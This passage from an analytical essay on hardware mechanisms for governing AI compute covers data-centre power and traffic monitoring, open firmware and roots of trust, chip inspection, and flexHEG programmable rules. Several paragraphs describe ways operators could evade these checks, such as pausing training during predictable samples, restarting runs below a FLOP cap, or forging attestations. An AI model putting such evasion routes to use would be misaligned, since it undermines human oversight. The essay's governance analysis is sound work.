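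Sensors nearer the chip may reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered models' architectures and weights from physical emissions, and others that reconstructed users' text from how a model distributed its work internally. Their classifier did neither, but a verifier who kept detailed recordings could try such attacks later.

The dispute resembles one over telephone records. In June 2013, NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' call records in bulk. The records contained numbers, times and durations, and officials stressed that they did not include what anyone said. Critics answered that calling patterns were revealing enough by themselves.

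Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford University tested the critics' claim on records from 823 volunteers. One volunteer had spoken to a cardiology practice and a pharmacy and had called a hotline for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred that this person had an irregular heartbeat and confirmed it from public information.

A data centre's owner is usually a company and would know about the tap, so the invasion of privacy is less serious. But both systems collect records about everyone to find a few offenders, and both can expose secrets without access to content. Traffic monitoring avoids the objection that key escrow allows messages to be read, but it is still open to the objection to unchecked surveillance.

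Congress ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records in 2015. Under the new law, telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to obtain particular ones. A similar rule could leave network flow records with the cloud provider until power readings or another signal gave reason to suspect a specific job. But a court order would not reassure a verifier who suspected the provider itself, or a government that suspected a rival's state-owned data centres.

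### Measuring less

A verifier can expose less by taking coarser readings, but power readings lose almost all their accuracy past a certain point. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, two readings a second worked about as well as 20. Detection of undisguised runs fell to 33% with one reading a second and was no better than chance with one every two seconds. Averaging each reading over half a second still allowed 94% detection, but averaging over a full second reduced it to 32%.

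An hourly electricity reading cannot identify training, though it can show whether a site is large enough for it. Even two readings a second are unlikely to reveal a model's architecture, because they cover a whole building and are five million times less frequent than those Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took.

Less frequent readings also work for power. An undisguised run shows up in almost every five-minute sample, so one sample a day at a random time would soon find it. Disguised runs are harder to detect. In the simulations, the test caught 75% of the best-disguised runs after six hours of observation and 87% after 24, and ninety daily samples add up to seven and a half hours. The sampling times must also be unpredictable, or the operator could pause training for the five minutes of each sample.

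Shortening the observation period protects traffic data much less, because Jiang and colleagues' system needed only one minute. A tap could instead report only the building's total traffic, which would hide the connections between individual GPUs. None of these studies measured how well that total would distinguish training from inference.

The readings could also stay on site. A computer beside the meter could run the test, send the verifier only the result and delete the readings. This would not make the test less accurate, but nobody could re-examine a disputed alarm, and both sides would have to trust the computer. They could instead keep the readings for a few weeks in a safe with two locks, one for each side. A thief who opened it would learn when the site had been training, but would not get the model or its training data.

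## Open firmware and open-source roots of trust

Two rivals who must trust the same computer can accept it more easily if both can inspect it. Owners of AI chips can inspect little today because manufacturers keep most of the firmware private. Whoever signs that firmware could add a function that copies out data, and an owner would struggle to notice. Open firmware, whose source code anyone can read, would give owners and outside experts a chance to find such a function. An open-source root of trust would also let them inspect the design of the circuits that check the firmware.

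Clipper's customers had the same difficulty. Because the Skipjack cipher was classified, the government invited five outside experts to examine it in 1993, and everyone else had to take their word that it was sound until the NSA declassified it in 1998. Within a year, academic cryptographers had published an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not on the full cipher, so the five experts seem to have been right. The escrow system did have a flaw, which Matt Blaze found in 1994 by experimenting with a device that used it. The receiving chip checked each LEAF with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random LEAFs until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts or 42 minutes on average, and then talk without giving the police a usable key.

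### From source code to a running chip

Published source code is not enough by itself, because a chip might run something else. Public inspection needs five links:

| Link | What it shows | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Published hardware design | How the circuits check firmware and what they can reach | A hidden circuit could override the firmware |
| Published source code | What the firmware tells the chip to do | Reviewers have to work backwards from the binary file |
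| Reproducible build | That the binary file came from that source code | Someone could add a back door during compilation |
| Public release log | Which versions the manufacturer has released | The manufacturer could secretly sign a special version for one customer |
| Attestation | That this chip started with a logged release | The chip could run a version that nobody has reviewed |

A compiler turns source code into the binary file that a chip runs. Two people who compile the same code often get slightly different files, because compilers record details such as the date and folder names. In a reproducible build, the developers keep those details constant, so anyone who follows the published instructions gets an identical file with the same hash.

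In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders altered the company's build system so that it inserted malicious code while compiling a network-management program. The stored source code looked clean, the company's signature was valid, and up to 18,000 customers installed the program. An outsider who rebuilt it from the clean source would have got a different hash from the released version's. A compromised compiler could still fool everyone who used it, so careful reviewers also build the program with a second, unrelated compiler or rebuild the compiler itself.

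A release log is a public list that its operator can add to but not rewrite. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers the whole list. Any change to an old entry changes the root. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2^20 is about a million. A dishonest operator could show one customer a different list, so independent witnesses sign each new root and customers reject roots without those signatures.

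If an owner accepts only firmware releases recorded in a public log, the manufacturer has to leave evidence of whatever it installs. The manufacturer can still sign harmful firmware, but with source code and reproducible builds, reviewers can look for harmful functions in the version every customer receives.

Detailed logs for server firmware are still mostly a proposal. Each server has a management controller, a small computer that can restart or update the server remotely, and the controller's firmware usually arrives as one large signed file. According to the industry group CHIPS Alliance (2026), engineers from Microsoft and the company KonaSense planned to propose a public log at a conference in October 2026. The log would have a separate entry for each package in the file, so a chip could prove which packages it was running.

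### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used a public release log for an AI service since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The check has four steps:

1. Apple records the hash of each software release in the log.
2. A server attests to the release it is running.
3. The user's device confirms that this release is in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

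Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it. Researchers can run the software on a Mac, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks they find. A harmful release could serve users for up to 90 days before outsiders could inspect it, but its hash would already be on record, so Apple could not deny having used it.

Apple's service has the last two links in the chain but not all of the first three. Apple has published the source code of some security components, but researchers have to study the rest as binary files, so they cannot rebuild the whole system from source. Apple also keeps its chip designs private. The service is still a useful precedent because it shows that a company can run a log and attestation for a very large number of customers. A data centre could apply the iPhone's rule and load a valuable model only after the chip had attested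 to a logged release.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two projects provide open-source roots of trust. One is OpenTitan, a complete design for a separate security chip with a small processor, memory, and accelerators for encryption and signatures. Google and its partners launched it publicly in 2019, and lowRISC, a British nonprofit, maintains it. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first version, which was shipping in Chromebooks by March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow?* identifies the first models as two versions of the Dell Chromebook 11. Google expected to have the chip in its own data centres later that year.

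Another version of OpenTitan is meant to go inside a larger processor. According to OpenTitan's timeline, Rivos, a start-up that designs AI processors, announced in October 2025 that it had sent a chip with this version to the factory. Customers cannot buy the chip yet.

Caliptra is a block of circuits that designers add to a processor, GPU or storage drive. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. The block holds the chip's identity key, measures firmware as the chip starts, and signs attestations. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, gives its size as 1,640,145 logic gates and 585 kilobytes of memory. At four transistors a gate and six for each bit of memory, that makes

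1,640,145 × 4 + 585 × 1,024 × 8 × 6 ≈ 35 million transistors

or about 0.04% of the 80 billion in an H100. The cost in silicon is therefore no reason for an AI chip maker to leave it out.

Anyone may use Caliptra or contribute to it, but a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra* (2025). Any three of the companies can therefore outvote the fourth. Regulators, customers and foreign governments can read the design but have no vote on it.

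Products containing Caliptra have begun to appear. ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's AST2700, a server management controller, includes it. ASPEED Technology (2024) expected mass production in 2025. Another supplier, Axiado, says it has built Caliptra into its server-control chip. Both chips manage servers and don't run AI workloads.

There is less evidence that Caliptra is in the AI chips themselves. According to CHIPS Alliance, the project's documents list Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server products as "committed" users, but this only shows a plan to use Caliptra. The consultancy ABI Research noted in an analysis written before 2026 that NVIDIA used a proprietary root of trust in its GPUs, even though it had co-founded Caliptra.

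### What remains closed in AI chips

In 2022 NVIDIA published the source code for the kernel part of its Linux GPU driver. That code relies on a small processor on the chip to do much of the work of managing the GPU, and NVIDIA distributes that processor's firmware only as a signed binary. The start-up code and the security processor's firmware are also closed. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence has the same limitation, because customers can inspect the program on their servers but not the firmware that supplies its data.

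AMD publishes more of its GPU software, including its Linux driver and most of its programming tools, but it also distributes its GPU firmware as binary files. The company plans to publish openSIL, new start-up firmware for its "Venice" server processors, as Mujtaba reports in *AMD Confirms openSIL Support For Zen 6 Ryzen "Medusa" CPUs*. OpenSIL starts the server's main processor, so publishing it would not reveal what a GPU's firmware does.

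Adding Caliptra to a GPU with closed firmware would let the chip prove which version of the firmware it had started, but owners would still not know what that version did. They could block the chip's access to outside networks to make data theft harder, but they would have to let some messages out if the chip needed to send nonces or attestations.

Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep firmware private. It can show competitors how a chip works, and it sometimes enforces the differences between cheap and expensive models. One compromise is a programme run by the Open Compute Project, a group of companies that share data-centre designs. An approved security firm reads the private source code and publishes a short report with the hash of the version it reviewed. Owners can check that they have that version, but they must trust the reviewer, as Clipper's customers had to trust the five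 experts.

Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* announced that the company had published the firmware and an audit report for the Azure Integrated HSM, a chip in every new Azure server that protects encryption keys. The chip is much simpler than a GPU, but Microsoft's decision shows that a large company can publish security firmware for hardware it already uses.

### Checking silicon against its design

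Publishing a chip's full design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for changes. Technicians remove the packaging, photograph the circuits with an electron microscope and strip the chip layer by layer. Software then compares the photographs with the layout, the detailed drawing the factory used.

In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this kind of comparison on four chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. AI chips have much smaller features still, so the result is only modestly encouraging.

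The number of chips to sample depends on the share that somebody has altered. The formula for re-running random segments of a training transcript applies here too. For a large batch, and a laboratory that recognises every altered chip, it gives:

| Share of chips altered | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

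If the laboratory recognised only 37 of every 40 altered chips, it would need 323 samples instead of 299 to detect a 1% share with 95% confidence. This assumes the misses are random. More samples do not help if a change is invisible to the microscope, as the altered chemical treatment that Cankaya describes might be.

Imaging destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each, 299 chips would cost about $9 million before any laboratory work, or 0.3% of the value of a batch of 100,000. That might be acceptable for a treaty. Fewer samples would detect a change to the masks, the stencils that print the circuits, because every chip made with those masks would have it. But sampling is a poor defence against an attack on a few chips. If someone altered ten of the 100,000, an inspector would have to destroy about 26,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. A customer that feared a targeted attack would do better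 to sample its own deliveries, if the attacker could not predict which chips it would choose.

The laboratory also needs the correct layout to compare the chip with. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their logical designs as code, which engineers have to convert into a layout for a particular factory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* leaves this conversion out of the project's specification. Factories usually treat many details of a layout as confidential, so inspectors would need the manufacturer's permission to see it. They would also have to confirm that it matched the published code. Most of an AI chip would be outside the open block, and a hidden circuit there could still read data.

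Infrared photography is a less precise check that leaves the chip intact. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a suitably packaged chip. The hardware designer Andrew Huang developed a cheap way to do this. *Baochip-1x*, an article on his blog bunniestudios, describes a "mostly-open" security chip that he designed because of doubts about whether people can trust hardware. The photographs show the arrangement of large blocks but not individual transistors. They might reveal a counterfeit or a large added circuit, but not a small change to a licence check.

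### Who controls updates

Owners who can read firmware may still be unable to change it. TiVo's video recorders ran Linux, and the company published its modified source code, but the recorders would not run versions that owners had altered. Similarly, an AI chip could have entirely open firmware but run only versions signed by the manufacturer.

OpenTitan supports "ownership transfer", which lets a new owner take over the right to approve the chip's software. Google says this helps end co-signing, in which another party must also sign each release, and gives owners full control over when they update. Caliptra 2.1 has a similar feature, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025).

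An owner with sole control over firmware signing could defeat a governance mechanism by signing firmware that lacks the licence check. Giving the manufacturer sole control brings back the risk of a forced update that steals data. A chip could instead require both signatures, so that neither party could install new firmware alone. The owner would have time to read the source code, rebuild the firmware from it and compare the hashes before signing.

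*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea for chips that enforce programmable rules. Several authorised parties would have to sign each update, and the owner could compile it from public source code. If the build were reproducible, those parties would need to send only their signatures, and the owner would not have to bring an unfamiliar program into the data centre.

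The right to refuse an update means little if the chip stops working without it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update about every three months, to fix flaws and keep the rules current. To protect owners from ever stricter rules, they suggest permanently approving one basic version, which might limit only the number of chips that can work together. Owners could always go back to that version. But if somebody found a serious flaw in it, nobody could withdraw it, and owners could go back to it to evade the limit.

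### Flaws in open code

The Heartbleed bug went unnoticed in OpenSSL for two years, even though the source code was public. Many of the world's websites depended on OpenSSL, yet the project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Anyone could review the code, but few people were paid to do it. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the bug in 2014.

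Open projects can also attract saboteurs. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux, then added a back door in 2024. Part of the back door was in the release files but not in the public code repository, so someone reading the repository would have missed that part. A Microsoft engineer discovered the back door within weeks, after noticing that remote logins took half a second longer than usual.

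OpenTitan and Caliptra have much more support than OpenSSL had. Google says OpenTitan's developers run more than 40,000 tests every night, covering over 90% of the design. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercise, so a high figure does not prove that the design is secure. Bryankel reports that outside firms also use mathematical methods to check properties of Caliptra.

Some reviewers attack the finished chip. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested OpenTitan with lasers, which can make a circuit skip a check, and looked for secret keys in its power use and other physical emissions. The institute's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes the tests, which other laboratories can repeat because the tools are public. The institute worked with Google and lowRISC, so a repeat by a laboratory with no connection to the project would be stronger evidence, particularly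 for a government that did not trust American companies.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Public source code helps attackers look for mistakes. The danger is greater for chips than for most software, because nobody can repair a fault in a chip's circuits after the chip is sold. Secrecy may delay a smuggler with little expertise, but it is less likely to stop a state that owns the chips and can study them for years.

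Keeping firmware secret may do little to secure it, as a flaw in an earlier NVIDIA chip shows. The Tegra X1, used in Nintendo's Switch game console, had closed start-up code fixed permanently in its circuits. In 2018, hackers announced that the code did not properly check the length of data received over USB, an error similar to Heartbleed. The flaw let them take control of the chip before later security checks ran. No update could fix the more than 14 million consoles already sold. Secrets can also leak all at once, as when Lapsus$ published some of NVIDIA's source code in 2022.

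Publishing a lock's design and code makes an attack easier to work out, but not easier to repeat on each chip. Publication therefore does little to weaken a lock that attackers can defeat only through delicate laboratory work on every chip. When a single software flaw would defeat the lock on every chip, publication helps attackers only if they find the flaw before reviewers do.

Outside review works best if manufacturers publish a design before they make the chip, while they can still correct the circuits. OpenTitan's developers worked in public for more than six years before the first products shipped. NVIDIA introduces a new generation of AI chips roughly every year, so outsiders could not give each whole GPU that much attention, but they could review a small root of trust that stayed nearly the same for several generations. Bryankel argues that such consistency lets companies focus on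 strengthening one design. But a flaw everyone missed could then affect several manufacturers' chips at once.

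## Programmable rule enforcement and misuse by those who control it

Publishing a chip's design lets outsiders see which rules it enforces, but somebody still has to write those rules. Who writes them matters most for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal to put a small programmable computer beside each AI chip. Unlike a licence check, which does one job, this computer could enforce almost any rule that its controllers agreed on. Governments could then respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the chip was made, but anyone who can change the rules could also use them against the chip's owner.

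David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency developed the original idea. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* outlined it, and an interim report by Petrie and colleagues added detail the same month. The agency also commissioned three longer papers, which appeared in 2025 and withdrew some of the earlier claims.

### How a chip would enforce a rule

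The main component is a "guarantee processor" that all instructions and data pass through on their way to or from the AI chip. It can also read some of the chip's memory. An interlock keeps the chip from running an instruction until the guarantee processor permits it. The guarantee processor also encrypts and signs what it sends to other chips, so thousands of chips can apply one rule to a shared job.

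*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains how this could limit the size of a training run:

1. When a chip starts, its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
2. The processor counts the chip's operations as it works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every session that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
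4. The receiving processor copies any sessions that its own log lacks. For sessions it already lists, it keeps the higher count.
5. If the total exceeds the limit, the processor blocks further work.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. A log of a million sessions would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

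A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping training just below it, saving the model, and loading it again as if it were new training data. The paper suggests that the processor accept large files from outside only if an auditor has either inspected them or had their hashes for at least three months. It estimates that a developer restarting after every 10^26 FLOP would then need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

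Other rules are much harder to turn into a program. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip cannot determine whether someone searching for a software flaw intends to repair it or exploit it. It also cannot easily detect that the model it is training is one of several that a developer will combine into a larger system.

The chip and the guarantee processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure, since an owner could otherwise bypass the processor. A fine conducting mesh in the walls could detect drilling, and a battery would keep the sensors working when the chip was unplugged. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the system would erase its secret keys and might also blow fuses across the AI chip to disable it permanently. The 2025 design keeps this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger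 it remotely. IBM sells such enclosures for encryption processors, but AI chips give off much more heat. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues did not know whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures, or what it would cost per chip.

### What leaves the device

Under the 2024 design, a chip would send information to an authority only after the chip's owner had reviewed and approved it. If the chip enforced every rule locally, it would not have to report anything. The owner could bring in updates by hand or over a one-way link. If a regulator wanted evidence, the processor could sign a statement that a model had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without giving the exact figure. According to the memo, this would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

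By 2025 the designers thought this was unrealistic, at least for early versions. Petrie and colleagues concluded that a chip could not check every relevant rule by itself, so owners would have to share some information. They also thought nobody could justifiably trust a new enclosure completely until it had been widely used. Inspectors would therefore have to visit, which would require a register of who had the chips and where. The Chip Security Act would let the US Commerce Department keep a similar record.

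Programmable rules also create a more serious risk to confidentiality, because the processor can read the chip's data and control who can decrypt its output. The 2024 report mentions a rule that would keep a model on its cluster until the developer had shared test results with a regulator. It also suggests that the mechanism could guarantee that a developer shares a finished model with other parties to a treaty. Both might be fair terms in a treaty that the developer's government had accepted, but a rule that made every chip encrypt a copy of its model to a government's key would be exceptional access. A chip that can only check licences could not enforce such a rule. FlexHEG could, so protection against it would depend on who approves the rules.

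### Who approves a new rule

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a simple arrangement for an international agreement. A few major states or groups of states act as approvers and must all sign any new rules. Each set of rules expires after about three months. If the approvers disagree about the next version, a smaller number of them can extend the current one.

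Requiring unanimity prevents a majority of approvers from imposing a rule on the rest, but it also lets the approver most tolerant of risk decide how strict the rules are. It does not protect states without a signature, because the approvers could agree on rules that harm them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one signature.

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines who can bring the system to a halt. If there are n approvers and m of them can extend the current rules, then

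refusals needed to stop every chip = n − m + 1

If all five approvers must sign an extension, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, the chips would stop only if all five refused, but any approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. If three signatures are needed, it would take three approvers to stop the chips or to secretly extend the old rules. To expose secret extensions, chips could attest to the version they are running, though a state could claim to have lost the chips that did not attest. The approvers could also keep their signing keys in devices that number every signature. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that idea to further research.

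Programmable rule enforcement is easier to abuse if an update can change who may approve later updates, as *Technical Options* would allow. If four of five approvers could pass such an update, they could remove the fifth permanently. The chip could guard against this by requiring more signatures to change the list of approvers than to make ordinary changes.

### General rules and decisions about one user

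A general rule applies to every chip alike, for example by requiring a safety test before any training run passes a certain size. Under discretionary enforcement, as the 2025 papers call it, an authority decides what a particular user or chip may do. An operating licence works this way, because the issuer can renew one company's licence and refuse another's. Requiring a chip to be near an approved landmark server can also allow discretion, because the server's operator could ignore requests from certain chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips make these requests anonymously and accept replies from servers run by several countries.

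Discretion to refuse licences can be useful. Suppose a government claims to have lost 5,000 chips, and its rivals suspect it has moved them to a secret data centre. If every licence issuer could show that it had refused licences for those chips, the rivals would have less to fear.

Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments could not use flexHEG to interfere with chips on an "arbitrary, ad hoc basis", but this is true only if the chips lack discretionary controls. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that device-specific licences would give a government substantially more power over individual users, which it might abuse. Even a general rule could single out one country by slowing a type of chip or model that only that country uses. Because each guarantee processor has its own identity, a programmer could also write a rule that applied only to listed chips.

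### Progress towards a working system

According to the 2024 memo, a concentrated effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It rated the technologies' readiness between 2 and 6 on a nine-point scale, with a target of at least 7. A team was already building a demonstration unit for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The unit used ordinary parts and open hardware and software, and was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

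*Technical Options* (April 2025) described the main components as still to be developed. It proposed a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with separate projects for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, a record of each computation and software to check that record. Its staffing estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. If that went smoothly, data centres could have the system within two to four years. Otherwise they would have to wait for chip makers to build it into new products. Ansari's low rating for the maturity of hardware enforcement came a year later, in April 2026.

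The record of computations may be the hardest part. If each chip generated 10 kilobytes of records a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte a second, too much for each guarantee processor to keep a full copy. The processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves and still catch a developer who lied about a small part of the computations.

### Lawful powers in the wrong hands

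If the enclosure never fails, no key leaks and the firmware has no errors, an owner cannot escape an unfair rule. Better engineering therefore protects everyone from dishonest owners but makes misuse by the rule-makers more harmful.

The Greek and Italian wiretapping scandals show how people can misuse a lawful wiretapping power. In Greece, intruders installed software in 2004 that turned on the unaudited wiretapping functions in Vodafone's switches and sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones. In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the attack and found that the intruders had altered 29 blocks of code while the switches were running and had hidden the changes from Vodafone's checks. Ericsson, which made the switches, found the software in March 2005. Vodafone removed it at once, which destroyed evidence and warned the intruders.

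A guarantee processor would be harder to attack this way because it would load only signed firmware. But checking firmware at start-up does not reveal changes made to code that is already running. Requiring several governments to approve each rule would not have stopped the Greek intruders, who never sought approval. They succeeded because the switch could already tap calls, just as a guarantee processor could already read data and block work.

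In September 2006, police arrested Telecom Italia's former head of security, Giuliano Tavaroli, over a scheme to compile secret files on thousands of people. The suspects had legitimate access, and press reports described an anti-fraud system that let staff search call records without leaving a trace. An employee in a licensing office could similarly abuse legitimate access by selling licences to smugglers or delaying a company's renewal as a favour to its competitor.

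A programmable rule can do harm that is harder to notice than a chip shutdown. If a rule slowed one developer's training by 5%, the developer's engineers might blame a faulty network. Open firmware would give them a better chance of finding the cause.

### Trusted computing and the owner override

Computer makers and their critics had a similar argument in the early 2000s. The Trusted Computing Group, whose members included Intel, IBM and Microsoft, wanted personal computers to contain a chip that could attest to what software the computer was running. Critics feared that websites and music publishers would refuse to deal with anyone who used unapproved software.

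Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). He accepted most of the new security features but objected that attestation was designed to treat the owner as an enemy. Under his "owner override", a person physically at the computer could make it sign any attestation the owner chose, even a false one. A remote hacker could not do this, so owners could still use attestation to detect tampering, and employers could use it to check the computers they owned. But a music publisher could no longer use it to control customers. The Trusted Computing Group did not adopt the proposal, because nobody could then trust an attestation from somebody else's computer.

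The same override that can protect an owner from outsiders would make flexHEG useless against an unwilling owner. A chip could report that it was enforcing a training limit of 10^26 FLOP while running without one, and the verifier could not tell the difference. This would defeat the purpose of the limit, which is to protect other people from the owner.

An owner could still have a right to leave, provided that the chip's attestations truthfully showed it was running without restrictions, so that other countries could respond. Petrie and colleagues also describe "binding commitments", in which an owner voluntarily locks a chip into a set of rules for a fixed period and proves it to others. The owner cannot cancel the commitment early, but nobody else can extend it. Two rivals could renew their commitments well before they expired, so that if one failed to renew, the other would have some warning.

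Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on proof alone may also be more stable than shared rules that the chips enforce. They consider two rival states that each decide whether to keep an agreement or race for dominance. In a simplified version of their calculation, keeping the present balance of power is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If c is the chance of catastrophe, a state that breaks the agreement first and then has a 75% chance of winning can expect

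(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 × (1 − c)

This is less than 1 when the chance of catastrophe is above about 11%, so cheating is not worthwhile. Their own model gives a threshold of about 10%. The result depends on the cheat's chance of winning, which enforced rules might raise. Under an agreement based on proof, the other state can drop its restrictions as soon as it detects cheating. If chips enforce the rules, it must first unlock its chips, while the cheat builds a lead.

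### Refusal as pressure

A government can use a licence to obtain something unrelated to the licence's purpose. In May 2025 the United States told suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence. It lifted the restriction in July as part of a trade arrangement that also covered Chinese exports of rare earths. In August NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI, but in both cases the US government was willing to bargain with licences.

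Unlike refusing an export licence, which affects only future purchases, refusing an operating licence also affects chips the customer already owns. If a company buys 10,000 chips for a data centre at $30,000 each and they last five years, every idle day wastes about $164,000 of the $300 million it spent, while the issuer loses little from the delay. A government could use the threat of refusal to demand that the company drop a customer, hand over information or support a policy, and it might succeed without ever refusing a renewal.

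Aarne and Petrie warn that a large majority of states could also use new rules to slow a leading AI developer's chips and make it share its technology. They describe a worse case, in which an approver secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign any more updates. If nobody else could extend the current rules, every other country's chips would stop.

Buyers have some power to resist because they can look for other suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit if buyers come to associate American chips with built-in enforcement. The risk of losing buyers makes a government less likely to threaten customers openly, but it does little to protect a company that has already filled a data centre with licensed chips.

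### Testing the safeguards

A limit built into the circuits would be the firmest protection, because no later majority could vote to remove it. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could enforce general limits on future rules. Engineers would first have to define terms such as "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect one in any program, and then write firmware that nobody could correct. Limiting what the processor can physically do would be easier. If the circuits let it slow the links between chips but gave it no way to stop a chip or send data out, no rule could make it do either. This would also rule out many of the uses the designers intend.

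The chip could also always allow certain uses, whatever happened to its licence. Besides work on small clusters, Petrie and colleagues suggest permanently approving particular tasks, such as running a model that regulators have found safe. A hospital could then keep its diagnostic system running during a dispute. An AI company would also be less vulnerable to threats, since it could keep serving customers with approved models while it was unable to train new ones. But as with the permanently approved basic firmware, nobody could withdraw an approval that proved to be a mistake.

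Requiring consent from several independent parties works well against one corrupt official or one government acting alone, but it does not stop those parties from combining against an outsider. For licences, the designers propose accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so a company's chips would stop only if all of them refused. This protects the company from coercion by any single government, but it also weakens export control, because a friendly government could keep a smuggler's chips running.

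If new rules took effect 90 days after approval, owners would have time to study the code, object or move their work elsewhere. However, attackers could learn about a flaw from a published security fix and exploit it until the fix took effect. The approvers could let urgent fixes skip the wait, but somebody might then present a new restriction as an urgent fix, so the urgent route should require more signatures than the ordinary one. The delay wouldn't protect owners if their licence renewals were refused. For that, they would need a stock of unused licences.

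Public logs have a similar gap. A log can show every rule and licence that an issuer signed, but an unjust refusal leaves no entry. According to *Technical Options*, proving that a party had not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that held its key. Applicants could partly fill this gap by recording their requests in the same log. If the issuer had to answer within a week and give a reason, courts and journalists could compare how it treated different companies. The log would also reveal who was buying computing power, so some customers would want to keep their names out of it.

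When rules expire under flexHEG, the chip stops or falls back to a restricted mode, so an approver gains leverage by withholding its signature. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless its holders renew it, could remove much of that leverage. With one in the hardware, the chip would run freely after the date, and the approvers would have to agree in order to keep their control. That is safer for owners, but if renewal had to be unanimous, a single approver could end the whole system by letting the date pass. A dishonest owner would also try to move the chip's clock forward, so the clock would need the same protection as the keys.

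### Flexibility against misuse

Experts at a 2025 RAND workshop found that broader mechanisms carry greater security and misuse risks. For example, a location check needs only a signature and a measured delay, and a fixed set needs control over the links between chips. The full flexHEG design needs access to instructions, data and memory, as well as software that can interpret them. It therefore has more code that could contain errors, and more people would have reason to want control of it.

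The designers value flexibility because narrow rules, such as a fixed cap, eventually go out of date. Aarne and Petrie add that governments would adopt such a system only if they came to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that they would then impose some form of control anyway. Without flexHEG, they might rely on more intrusive inspections and reporting. This is a reasonable argument for using flexHEG in an emergency, but a weaker one for building the full capability into chips beforehand, because the capability would remain even if the emergency never came.

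*Technical Options* suggests requiring fewer signatures to change a number within a set range than to change the whole system. A chip maker could go further and allow changes only to the number. The circuits might count FLOP and compare the total with a limit that approvers could set anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28. The approvers could raise the limit as technology improved, but could never order the chip to hand over a model or stop work below 10^26. They also could not respond if the most dangerous models turned out to need less computation than that.

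## Complexity and availability when mechanisms are combined

Most detailed proposals combine several mechanisms, because each leaves a gap that another can fill. A licence can stop a chip but does not show where it is, so it can be paired with a location check, which shows roughly where the chip is but cannot stop it. Both fail if the owner can replace the firmware they rely on, so the chip has to reject unsigned firmware. A distant verifier also needs attestation to know which firmware the chip started with. Ansari proposes combining six mechanisms for an international treaty, including meters on the chip, off-switches and inspections.

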